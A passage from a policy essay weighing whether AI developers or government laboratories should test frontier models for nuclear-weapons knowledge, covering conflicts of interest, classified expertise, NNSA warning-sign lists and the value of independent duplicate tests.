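A developer also has a conflict of interest, because a bad test result may force it to delay a product while its rivals sell theirs. Developers can answer that they would suffer badly if their model helped someone attack a city, and that California now requires them to follow their own published rules. That answer would be stronger if outsiders could see the results. A delay costs money immediately, while a nuclear attack is unlikely in any given year, so a company has a reason to interpret a doubtful result in its own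 favour, and secrecy makes that easy.

Governments have their own interests. Salem reports that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each in 2025, so one part of the US government buys AI from the companies that another part would be testing. Officials can also act on what they learn. Ten days after the June order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, citing a potential security issue, and the company disabled the models for every customer. A developer that saw this might hesitate to volunteer a worrying nuclear result.

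Lack of classified knowledge is the most serious objection to company testing, because Google's expert may not recognise a real secret in one of Gemini's answers. A developer can reply that it doesn't need to know the secret if the government tells it what to look for, as the NNSA did when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs. That worked because officials were willing to write an unusually open document, and Google would need a similar list or access to the same one. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way.

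Few people understand both weapons physics and nuclear policy, and if five companies each hire one, all five may spend a year writing much the same questions. A government laboratory could instead write one good test and run it on every company's models, which would also make the results comparable.

Some duplication is useful, though. If two independent tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that both miss it is 9%. Tests written from the same textbooks will miss many of the same things, so the real improvement would be smaller. Companies also need nuclear experts for work that a government can't easily do for them, such as adjusting a filter that keeps blocking engineering students' questions. If all developers relied on one shared test and its questions leaked, they would all lose their main nuclear test at once.
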